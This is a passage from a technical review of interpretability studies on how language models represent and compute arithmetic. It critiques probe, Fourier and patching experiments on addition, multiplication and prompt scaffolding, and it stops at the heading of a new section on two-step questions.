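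Zhang then ran the models on these texts and trained probes to identify which relation, such as a perimeter or an area equation, was being expressed at each mathematical operator. From a quarter of the way through the network, the probes were almost perfect on both right and wrong answers. Zhang reports F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.95 to 1.00, and a gap of at most 0.03 between right and wrong answers. However, the table includes one pair of scores of 0.94 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones, so the largest gap is 0.04. Two other measures of how the models represent the variables differed by no more than 0.02 between right and wrong answers.

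A clear structure therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even within one model and one problem. This limits any general claim that structure tracks behaviour, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier correlation, which concerned circles of numbers.

Zhang also concludes that the models understood the problems and that the errors must arise "downstream of the residual stream", for example in arithmetic or in the final choice of words. The experiment doesn't support this, partly because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt. A transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations are identical until the first token where the answers differ, which random sampling selects. Whatever the model understood or misunderstood from the prompt was therefore the same for both answers.

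Once the answers diverge, the probe reads equations the model has already begun to write. It can recognise an area equation even if the problem didn't require one or the model then multiplies incorrectly.

"Downstream of the residual stream" is also an odd place to look for an arithmetic error, because little comes after the stream except the final scoring of tokens. A wrong product would be in the stream too, but Zhang probed for relations and variables, not numerical results.

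Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a three-digit addition problem is correct. The probes were right more than 90% of the time. Probes trained on plain sums also worked on the addition steps in written solutions to word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps improved its accuracy.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) studied models trained on artificial school maths problems. Many of the models' mistakes began when they wrongly represented a quantity as necessary or as ready to be calculated. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote the first step of its solution.

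Zhang's data also have a labelling problem. The scoring program discarded some of Qwen's answers about the falling ball as off-topic, but 82% of these contained a correct result in a format the program didn't recognise. Qwen's answers about the ball produced only 46 pairs, and Zhang estimates that relabelling would yield more than 150.

In a related experiment on Phi-2, Zhang tried to make the model write the perimeter equation by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. At layer 8, the number of answers that included the equation rose from 0 to 4 out of 20. At layer 16, the push had no effect, although probes could decode the relation there almost perfectly. Zhang calls this a "dead zone", where the information is still present but the model no longer uses it.

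That is possible, since in Llama-3.1-8B changing the starting month also stops affecting the answer once layer 18 has computed the sum. But a difference of 0 against 4 out of 20 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so even the effect at layer 8 is uncertain. The push may also have been too weak at layer 16, because activations tend to grow with depth. The length of the activations increased three- to ninefold over the five layers that Kumar and colleagues measured.

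### A sum the probe cannot find

Probes can also fail on a quantity that a model must have computed. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits. Using numbers below 1,000, they trained linear probes to read last digits from the activations at the point where the answer begins. They did the same with a second copy, which received extra numerical features as input and was also trained to represent properties such as digit positions and carries.

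| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number (probe) | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of the second number (probe) | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Last digit of the sum (probe) | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Sums correct, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Sums correct, 16 or 17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Sums correct, 18 or 19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the probe for the sum's last digit barely beats the 10% expected from guessing. But the model gets 94.4% of its sums right, so it must compute the last digit somewhere. About half of the probed sums are below 1,000 and are single tokens, so their last digit must be in the residual stream when the model predicts its first number token. The probe may have read the wrong layer, or read one token too early if the model writes a space first. The probe also tested only for a circular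 representation of the digit, and the model may use a different one.

The extra training made the sum's last digit much easier to read and helped the model add numbers slightly longer than those in training, but the model still failed almost completely on numbers with 18 or 19 digits. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information is not enough for a model to extend addition to longer numbers. They add that their probes can't distinguish a failure to apply the procedure from a failure to represent such long numbers.

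## Specialisation: do adding and multiplying use different structures?

Toy networks place numbers on circles in ordinary order when they learn to add, and in the order of their exponents (the discrete-log basis) when they learn to multiply. Zhang looked for this difference in the same five small language models and did not find it.

### The discrete-log test

Zhang measured Fourier concentration for multiplication modulo 59 in both orders. The last column repeats the exponent-order scores for addition.

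| Model | Multiplication, ordinary order | Multiplication, exponent order | Addition, exponent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.378 | 0.194 | 0.197 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.374 | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.352 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.342 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.474 | 0.276 | 0.321 |
| Grokked toy network | 0.105 | 0.555 | 0.095 |

In the grokked network, multiplication scores much higher in exponent order, but all five language models show the reverse. If the language models had a discrete-log basis for multiplication, their exponent-order scores should also be higher for multiplication than for addition, but the average is 0.24 for both. *LLM Internals for Math Reasoning* concludes that representational structure transfers from toy networks to language models, but specialisation by operation does not.

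The scores suggest that these models have no discrete-log basis for 59, but this is weak evidence against specialisation because each modulus has its own discrete-log basis. The next table gives the exponents of a few numbers written as powers of 2 modulo two neighbouring primes.

| Number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent modulo 59 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Exponent modulo 61 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 49 |

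A model that had learned the order for modulus 61 would look disordered in a test for modulus 59. Ordinary text gives a model no reason to learn either order, because it contains 8 × 9 = 72 but almost never states that 72 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 59.

Training on text does reward one kind of modular multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so finding it is multiplication modulo 10, which splits into modulo 2 and modulo 5. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 3, so a discrete-log circle would put 2 and 3 opposite each other, although they are neighbours in ordinary order. Zhang reports no such test. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a model could simply memorise the products of all 100 pairs of digits.

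The comparison with the toy network is also uneven. The toy scores seem to come from two separate networks, each with embeddings trained for a single operation. A language model uses the same embedding for 7 in every context. Structure specific to an operation can appear only from the plus or multiplication sign onwards, because the activation at the first number can't depend on later text at any layer.

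### What ordinary multiplication requires

To multiply 23 by 17 on paper, you start with 3 × 7 = 21, write 1 and carry 2. The tens column is 2 × 7 + 3 × 1 + 2 = 19, so you write 9 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and the answer is 391. A fair test for specialisation would check for these digit products and carries, and for the size of the numbers on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms.

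In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues found digit products in a two-layer transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly. They had trained it on solutions with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed. Each attention head in the first layer combines a digit from one number with a digit from the other and stores the result at an intermediate position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer collects the pairs that belong to that column. A linear probe could read the column total, including the carry, much more accurately from this network than from one that had failed to learn the task.

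This network represents digits in ordinary order. A few waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 reproduce its final activations, which place the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another. A network can therefore multiply perfectly with the kind of basis that Zhang took as a sign of missing specialisation. This network is a multiplier because of the digit pairs its attention heads combine.

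*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that a similar network represents each carry as an angle on a ring. Patching activations from another problem transferred that problem's carry in up to 84% of cases for one of the middle columns.

Both of these networks learned only multiplication. In pre-trained models, Kumar and colleagues looked for digit products and carries among many other quantities. Nearly all were decodable, but most of their shapes were inherited from those of related quantities. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test by giving Gemma4-12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, products of a number up to 99 and a single digit. For 47 × 6, the intermediate values are 7 × 6 = 42 and, with the 4 carried, 4 × 6 + 4 = 28. The answer, 282, is 28 followed by the 2 from 42.

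Gemma arrives at the product gradually. Long waves gave its approximate size at layers where a probe could not yet identify it exactly, and the exact product became readable around layer 35 of 48. Juan and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, the method that located the sums in Llama's calendar questions, to find directions that control each intermediate value. The units product (42 in the example) had its clearest effect around layer 36, while the other intermediate value had a weaker effect spread over the later layers. In a controlled version of the test, patching changed this other value almost every time but produced the complete intended answer much less often.

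Gemma therefore represents quantities needed only for multiplication, and these somewhat influence its answers. A test for a discrete-log basis would miss this kind of specialisation.

### A logarithmic scale

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) explains why a logarithmic scale would help with multiplication. Numbers stored as sines and cosines are easy to add, but multiplying them requires a computationally intensive conversion that amounts to decoding them into digits. If the angles are proportional to the logarithms of the numbers, multiplication becomes a rotation. Unlike the discrete logarithm, the ordinary logarithm involves no modulus. However, it is poorly suited to exact answers because 391 and 392 are over a hundred times closer together on this scale than 3 and 4, so a model would still have to find the last digit in some other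 way.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that language models compress their representations of numbers much like a logarithmic number line. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at all 16 layers of the main analysis in both models. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing.

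The logarithmic scale may have nothing to do with multiplication. Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, and Cacioli argues that this alone may be enough to produce the scale. The causal evidence is mixed. Cacioli pushed activations along the direction for logarithmic size while a model judged which of two quantities was larger. In early layers, this changed the judgement about four times as much as pushing in random directions, but only 1.2 times as much in later layers, where the logarithmic spacing is clearest. Cacioli tested comparison, not multiplication, so it remains unknown whether models multiply by adding logarithms.

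### One frame for addition and subtraction

Subtraction is a better candidate for sharing structure with addition, because on a circle it is the same rotation in the opposite direction. Juan and colleagues' main experiments compare the two operations using problems such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, which both make 52. The model receives each problem either as typed text or as a picture of the expression.

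For each of the four combinations, the researchers found 22 directions at layer 43 that control the answer. They then tested whether the directions learned for one combination also controlled the answer in another. A score of 100% means that they did so as well as the directions learned for that second combination.

| What changes | Borrowed directions | After rotating and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
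| Operation only | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Text or image only | 53.2% | 91.4% |

Addition and subtraction thus share most of the directions that control their results. Text and images share fewer, but a single rotation and rescaling matches them, so the numbers are arranged in nearly the same way. Juan and colleagues call this a common numerical frame and reproduced the main findings in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

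The frame describes how the model stores a result, which it could have computed in different ways. Layer 43 comes well after the layer where the answer first becomes readable. The same geometry appeared when the model only had to repeat a number, which involves no arithmetic.

Multiplication looks more separate. The subspaces for the product and its intermediate values overlap with one another more than with those for sums and differences, and Juan and colleagues call them "a second family". This separation may come partly from the length of the answers. Sums and differences in this experiment never exceed 99, while products go up to 891. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so at the end of the prompt it is often about to write a hundreds digit for a product and a tens digit for a sum.

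The study gives another reason not to rely on Fourier measurements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 controlling directions closest to Fourier features recovered 84% of the full effect on the answer, but the 11 closest in Gemma recovered only 23%. Even a well-chosen Fourier test could therefore miss most of what Gemma uses.

### Neurons shared between operations

Studying individual neurons is a more direct way to examine the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3 8B by their effect on the answer, separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other.

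Baeumel and colleagues found less sharing between addition and subtraction in the same model. For each operation, they took the 100 neurons per layer that respond most reliably to the digits in a given position, then compared the two sets. The operations shared 19% of these neurons for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Two random sets of 100 from a layer of about 14,000 neurons would share less than one on average, so even the lowest figure is far above chance.

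The two studies differ partly because they select neurons differently. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 2 could help with both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, so a ranking by effect on the answer would count it as shared. A neuron that responds to the pair 7 and 5 might help only with addition, because the same digits give a different result in a subtraction. This would also explain how a model can store the results of different operations in common directions while computing them with mostly different neurons.

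Overlap figures also depend on the size of the parts and the method for finding them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits, the parts of a model that matter most for a task, for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own. One method gave circuits for different tasks an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the circuits two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Finding that addition and multiplication depend on the same MLP blocks would therefore be little evidence that they share an algorithm.

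Individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by about 27 to 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's neurons. But only about 4% of the neurons that were important for a typical example were also important in at least half of the examples of the same task. A low overlap between two operations may therefore partly reflect variation from one problem to the next. The overlap between two separate sets of additions would be a useful baseline for Baeumel and colleagues' figures.

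Addition was an exception among the whole-component circuits. Disabling the components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. Li and Subramani did not test multiplication, so their results show that addition relies on specialised components but not whether multiplication uses them too.

The evidence suggests that models use much of the same structure to store the results of addition and subtraction, but partly separate structures to compute them. Multiplication seems more separate, although no study compares it with addition on equal terms.

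### Different digits of the same answer

A model might also specialise by digit position, with separate structures for units, tens and hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues support this with patches that changed one digit of a sum, and the patches also worked for subtraction. In Llama 3 8B, the subtraction patches produced exactly the intended answer 49% of the time for the units, 19.5% for the tens and 51% for the hundreds.

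Carries gave a further sign of separation. In one test, the researchers patched the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. Adding the units in the first sum, 7 + 5, produces a carry, so if the units neurons also held that carry, the new answer should be 582. The patch mostly raised the probability of 572, so the model seems to determine the carry elsewhere.

How a model writes numbers affects this kind of specialisation. Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it needs all the digits at once. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that, at the end of the prompt, Gemma had a very large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens and none for the units.

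In the newer Gemma4-12B, Juan and colleagues found that the later digit is already present at this point. They divided the 22 directions that control the answer into 9 that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. They then replaced one answer with another in the 13 hidden directions, using pairs with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the model's top choice for the second digit changed to that of the new answer. These directions hold the whole number, so the model is separating the digit it writes now from what it keeps for later, rather than calculating each digit separately.

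For addition and subtraction, the evidence on digit positions therefore favours partial separation. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test multiplication, where independent positions would be less useful because each digit of the answer can depend on several positions. For example, the tens digit of 23 × 17 depends on all four digits of the factors.

### Formats and tasks

The evidence mostly suggests that models use the same structures across formats. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) ranked neurons in GPT-J by their effect on different kinds of question and compared the top 400 of 4,096 for each kind.

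| Compared with arithmetic in numerals | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in number words | 50% |
| Retrieving a number from the prompt | 22–23% |
| Recalling a fact | 9–10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

Naganna and colleagues found neurons shared across equations, code and word problems, but the evidence for sharing is weaker for multiplication. Copying these neurons' activations into failed runs repaired more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, but only 80% to 85% in multiplication. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons followed the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with 20.1% for multiplication. The difference was smaller on a looser measure, the average overlap in rule types between two formats (0.83 for addition and 0.76 for multiplication). Naganna and colleagues identified neurons separately for each operation and did not compare the operations with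 one another.

Different tasks use more separate structures, even when the input is the same. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) extracted circuits from five language models for ten tasks. To test whether one task's circuit could do another task, they let only that circuit work normally and replaced all other signals with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer.

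The circuits for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 and "two times one plus three" were similar and could largely substitute for each other. The model used a different circuit when it had to spell out 2 * 1 + 3 in words without calculating it. This difference is less surprising given that the main analysis scored only the first word of the answer. In the spelling task that word is "two", so the model only had to name the first number.

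Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from those for grammar and word meaning. Even the circuits for deciding which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first and for doing the calculation could not fully perform each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not solve such expressions step by step as people do. They also warn that low overlap does not necessarily mean independence, because a few important connections can support several tasks.

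Tasks that need the same calculation can share much more structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that add ordinary numbers also add months, weekdays and hours. The evidence therefore suggests that different kinds of task use separate structures, while tasks that differ only in wording or subject share them.

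## Scaffolding: how prompts and training aids change the result

A pre-trained model's accuracy on a sum can depend heavily on how the sum is presented, whereas a grokked network always receives its problems in the same form and needs no help to solve them. Zhang used six prompt templates to test three of the five small language models on the same kind of addition.

| Template | Pythia-410M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-135M |
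|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 37% | 4% |
| Answer marker only | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Chat format | 2% | 91% | 3% |
| Chain-of-thought tags | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Worked examples | 1% | 100% | 69% |
| Mention of a tool | 0% | 100% | 1% |

The chat format is the layout of the conversations on which developers train models to follow instructions. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Zhang concludes that such scaffolds "unlock latent capability", since the weights are the same in every row. (Such small models are no guide to the arithmetic of current large ones.)

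The prompt also changed the internal measurements. Fourier concentration in Qwen's residual stream rose from 0.48 with the plain prompt to 0.63 with worked examples. Zhang gives no figures for the other four templates. The figure for the chat format would be the most useful, because that format brought Qwen to 91%, apparently without any examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to help Qwen in this table, where it doubles the plain score. In an earlier test on the same project page, it lowered accuracy from 37% to 32%, which Zhang attributes to other text breaking up the answer. With 100 problems per condition, though, a five-point difference would occur by chance almost half the time. The two results may also be compatible, because if the chain-of-thought template in the table uses the chat format too, its score should be compared with 91% rather than the plain score. Asking for reasoning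 would then have lowered accuracy in both tests.

Pythia didn't improve with any template, and Zhang takes this as a sign that a model needs instruction tuning before prompts can help. Results from other base models, which also lack instruction tuning, contradict this. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-J and Phi-2 could do additions when given four examples but not without any. The questions were in English, which may partly explain the failures without examples, since GPT-J did well on two-digit sums in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 base models on additions and subtractions in numerals, with one worked example in each prompt. The median accuracy was 87.4%, and even the smallest model, with 600 million weights, scored well above chance. Pythia's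 size or training data is therefore a more likely explanation than its lack of instruction tuning.

### Format, task or computation

"Latent capability" could mean several things. A model might calculate the right sum under the plain prompt but write it in a form that the scoring program rejects, so the examples only fix the format. It might be able to add but not treat the plain prompt as a request for a sum, so the examples identify the task. Or the examples might make it calculate in a different way, in which case the ability was not simply present already. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

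| Test | Examples fix the format | Examples identify the task | Examples change the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the plain answers leniently | The gap closes | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| Look for the correct sum inside failed plain runs | Present | Absent or weak | Absent or weak |
| Compare the important neurons in successful runs with and without examples | The same | The same | Different, or additional ones |

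The second test is the most informative, and patching would suit it better than a probe. One could insert the activations that carry the sum in a failed plain run into a run with worked examples, and see whether the model writes the sum from the failed run. If it does, the plain prompt had already produced the right sum. The third test is possible because Qwen gets 37% of the plain prompts right, which provides successful runs for comparison.

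A popular alternative is to give examples with wrong answers, such as 27 + 35 = 81, which show the format without showing how to add. However, these don't separate the first two explanations well, because models can recognise a task from examples even when the answers are wrong, as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes recognising a task and learning a new one from examples to different attention heads, so disabling each group of heads in turn might separate the explanations better.

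Zhang reports none of these tests, but the template scores allow some inferences. Marking where the answer goes didn't help Qwen by itself, but the chat format and the mention of a tool helped a great deal, which suggests that Qwen doesn't need to learn addition from the examples. Only examples helped SmolLM2. It may have answered the other prompts in full sentences that the scoring program rejected, or it may have failed to add. Reading its answers would quickly show which happened.

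*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) provides independent evidence that format matters for small models. Requiring a specific output format sharply reduced accuracy, particularly for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Worked examples made up for much of the loss. With Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, they often raised accuracy above the level reached when any output format was acceptable, an extra gain that format alone can't explain.

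Examples can also change the form of an answer without improving it. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model whose training material is restricted by school grade, and compares several styles of worked solution for the same word problems. The model matched the length of its answers to the examples, but only solutions in ordinary prose made it more accurate than it was with no examples. All the other styles made it less accurate.

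The work of de Varda and colleagues is closer to the second explanation. They gave their 13 models the same problems in numerals and in words, again with one example in the matching format. Median accuracy fell from 87.4% in numerals to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for problems in numerals, then measured how strongly those neurons contributed to the answers when the problems were in words.

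The answer was almost always wrong when these neurons contributed weakly, and more likely to be right, though far from certain, when they contributed strongly. In English, correct answers relied on these neurons significantly more than wrong ones did in 12 of the 13 models. So a model may be able to do the arithmetic but fail because the wording doesn't activate the neurons it needs. This fits the repair experiment by Naganna and colleagues, in which copying the activations of shared neurons from a successful format corrected most failures. Wording may not be the only obstacle, because a model that has to answer in Italian words can also calculate correctly and then make a mistake in writing the answer. De Varda and colleagues point out that two formats can use the same neurons without using the same algorithm.

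### When examples do change the calculation

The clearest case of changed computation comes from a task where ordinary addition gives the wrong answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. All six added the extra 1 at least some of the time, and did so more often with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

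Ye and colleagues traced the extra step in Gemma 2 9B and propose the following mechanism:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model prepares the answer 2, but the next token is 3. Attention heads at the position of the 3 record the mismatch.
2. At the last equals sign, a second group of heads looks back at the earlier answers and retrieves "add 1".
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

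They tested the second group by replacing the outputs of six heads with their outputs from a prompt with ordinary sums. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After the replacement, it always gave the correct ordinary sum. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

Several heads each carry part of the instruction. One raises the score of the next number up, another lowers the score of the number below, and a third raises the scores of all larger digits. When the researchers added the combined outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number, the model's prediction shifted up by one. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a related task in which Llama 3 8B has to work out from examples which fixed number to add. They traced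 this ability to just three attention heads.

In Gemma, the examples add a step to ordinary addition without changing the addition itself. Zhang's examples presumably showed ordinary sums, which have no mismatch for this mechanism to record, so it would add nothing. Changed computation is therefore the least likely explanation for Qwen's improvement, but it remains possible because Qwen2.5-0.5B is far smaller than the models in which researchers have found these heads.

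Some prompts supply part of the solution. Zhang tested seven models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on three word problems, with and without the relevant equations, constants and physical constraints. With this help, the models mentioned on average 20 percentage points more of the required constraints, but they solved no more problems in total. Phi-2 solved two more and Qwen2.5-3B two fewer, though these individual changes mean little with only three problems per model. In another test, supplying the equation removed the harder part of the task. Qwen2.5-3B always wrote a correct program when given the equation, but formulated the problem correctly in only two of eight attempts when given the text.

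### Correct sums behind wrong answers

Feucht and colleagues have already run a version of the patching test on Llama-3.1-8B, which computes an ordinary sum and then converts it into a month. They patched from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", into unrelated additions. In 63% of cases, the model then wrote the correct sum for the month question (30 in this example, which should become June).

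The rate across all month questions was also a little over 60%. The model therefore seems to reach the correct sum about as often when its final answer is wrong as when it is right, and most errors probably arise when it converts the sum to a month. For larger sums, it also tends to miss the right month by a consistent number of places, which would be odd if it had simply failed to calculate the sum.

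Llama does worse when the prompt states the modular arithmetic explicitly than when it asks a calendar question. Feucht and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with a and b up to 200 and k between 2 and 100. Accuracy was low for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Large numbers were not the only reason, because the model still did worse than on the calendar questions when the researchers restricted the sums to the same range. It got 65% to 71% of the calendar questions right for offsets of up to two full cycles.

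The calendar wording works as a scaffold, although it contains no hint about how to calculate. Llama may have learned from text what comes after December without learning to apply the same step to "mod 12". Feucht and colleagues don't report whether Llama computes a + b correctly when it fails on the explicit prompts. Patching the result into an ordinary addition would show whether the notation disrupts the sum or only the conversion.

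Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, looked for correct results hidden inside Llama 3.2 3B when it got ordinary arithmetic wrong. Their probes, made of sine waves and trained on the model, found the correct result for 56.8% of its subtraction errors, 26.3% of its multiplication errors and 94.4% of its division errors.

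These percentages are weaker evidence than the 63% from patching, because the model never wrote the hidden results. A probe that reads many layers also has many chances to find the right number by chance, especially if there are few possible results. But Štefánik and colleagues also removed single layers that seemed to overwrite correct results, and this helped in four of six cases. Removing one layer raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, and three removals each eliminated between 27% and 64% of the errors in division. So at least some later layers spoil answers that the model could otherwise have given.

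### Multiplication learned with intermediate steps

Researchers can also use a scaffold during training and remove it before the test. Bai and colleagues did this with a multiplication network, using written intermediate steps as the scaffold. The network learned to get every four-digit product right, while the same architecture got only about 1% right after ordinary training on problems and answers.

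At first, the training text for 12 × 34 contained the partial products 48 and 360 and their running total, 408, followed by the answer. After each pass through the 80,800 examples, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps. The network had to compute the deleted steps internally while it could still read the later ones. After 13 passes, it received only the two factors and produced the answer directly.

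The difficulty lies in how many digits each part of the answer depends on. Numbering the digits from the right, starting at 0, the total for column k is

ĉ(k) = Σ a(i)·b(j) + r(k−1), summed over all i + j = k,

where a(i) and b(j) are digits of the two factors and r(k−1) is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of ĉ(k) is the answer's digit, and the rest is the next carry. With four-digit factors, the digit in column 3 depends on ten digit products, four in its own column and six that can reach it through carries.

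With ordinary training, the network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit, then column 2, but never columns 3 to 6. It still got about 81% of individual digits right, or six to seven of the eight in a typical answer, so its 1% accuracy on whole answers understates how much it learned. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way. Large enough scale may still help, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-weight model that reached 95% through ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang found a similar weakness in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got 86% of its products right and made its mistakes in the middle digits.

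Column 2 shows how the successful network stores and retrieves its digit pairs. This column requires a(2)·b(0), a(1)·b(1) and a(0)·b(2). When the network reads b(0), first-layer attention heads combine a(2) with b(0) and store the pair at that position. When it reads b(2), they store the other two pairs. Just before the network writes the column 2 digit, second-layer heads attend to both positions. The unsuccessful network lacks these links, and changing a digit in one factor often doesn't change the middle digits that should depend on it. Its final activations also show no sign of the pentagons on which the successful network places the digits.

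To check that the column totals were what the failing network lacked, Bai and colleagues replaced the written steps with an extra term in the training loss:

L = L_LM + λ · L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_aux uses a simple linear readout attached to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and penalises the squared difference between the readout's output and the correct ĉ(k). The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. It also formed a similar pattern of stored pairs, along with one head that attends to all the necessary digits at once, so the two aids led to related but not identical solutions.

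This intervention worked better than the Fourier penalty on Pythia-70M, which reached only 20.3%. The tasks and networks differ, and so does the kind of help. The Fourier penalty prescribes the shape of the number embeddings, whereas the column totals specify which intermediate results the network has to calculate.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that multiplication seems to depend on distant digits only because models receive the numbers as a one-dimensional sequence. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. This account is easier to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' than the title suggests, because the grid already brings together the digit pairs that their network has to find with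 its attention heads.

The effects of training aids don't simply add together when the aids are combined. In *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, Zhang combined the Fourier penalty with curricula, which train a toy network on easier or related material first. The table shows how many passes the network took to grok with two of the four curriculum settings.

| Curriculum | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 10 |
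|---|---|---|---|
| None | stalled | 5,290 | 1,416 |
| Related task first | 12,559 | 11,027 | 10,059 |

The curriculum enabled the network with no penalty to grok, but made training much slower when the penalty was strong. Several runs in the full set finished just after pass 10,000, which suggests that the preliminary phase lasted that long and the network then grokked almost at once. An aid can also impose the wrong structure. A different penalty, which favoured simple spectra without specifying the frequencies, made a stalled multiplication network generalise after 23,217 passes, but it failed on addition because it reduced the representation to one dimension when the network needed about five.

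### Measuring on the same prompt

Changing the prompt can raise Qwen's accuracy from 37% to 100%, so its internal structure has to be measured with the same prompt as its accuracy. The concentration was 0.48 and the accuracy 37% with the plain prompt, compared with 0.63 and 100% with the worked examples. Combining figures from different prompts would describe a state the model was never in. For example, pairing 0.48 with 100% would suggest that weak structure is enough for perfect addition, and pairing 0.63 with 37% would suggest that stronger structure doesn't help.

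Even matched measurements can mislead when they come from different prompts. Adding examples might raise concentration by making the numbers in the context more regular, and raise accuracy by setting the format, even if the two are unrelated. A better test would use the same prompt throughout and compare concentration on sums the model gets right with concentration on sums it gets wrong. Researchers also need to measure at the token from which the model produces its first digit, since that token's position can change with the template.

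A probe trained on one kind of prompt may fail on another even if the model still represents the number. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on numbers in natural text also worked well on equations, but probes trained on equations transferred less well to natural text. Training probes on varied contexts is therefore safer when comparing templates.

The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. Across the three models in the template experiment, the correlation between Zhang's main concentration scores and accuracy is 0.91 with the plain prompt but 0.49 with worked examples. The correlation falls mostly because SmolLM2, which has the lowest concentration, improves from 4% to 69% accuracy. Three models are too few to establish either correlation, but a ranking based on plain prompts would have placed SmolLM2 next to Pythia, which can barely add.

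## Evidence outside arithmetic: two-step questions and delayed generalisation in pre-training

Llama-3.1-8B answers month questions in two steps, an addition and a conversion, and most of its errors seem to arise in the second. Factual questions can also take two steps. To name the capital of the country where Pelé was born, a model has to recall Brazil and then Brasília. If it answers immediately, both steps have to happen inside the network. Toy networks can learn to answer such questions by grokking, so we can compare them with pre-trained models on a task that doesn't involve arithmetic. Grokking might also occur during pre-training on text, and two studies have looked for it.

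### A two-step circuit in grokked networks

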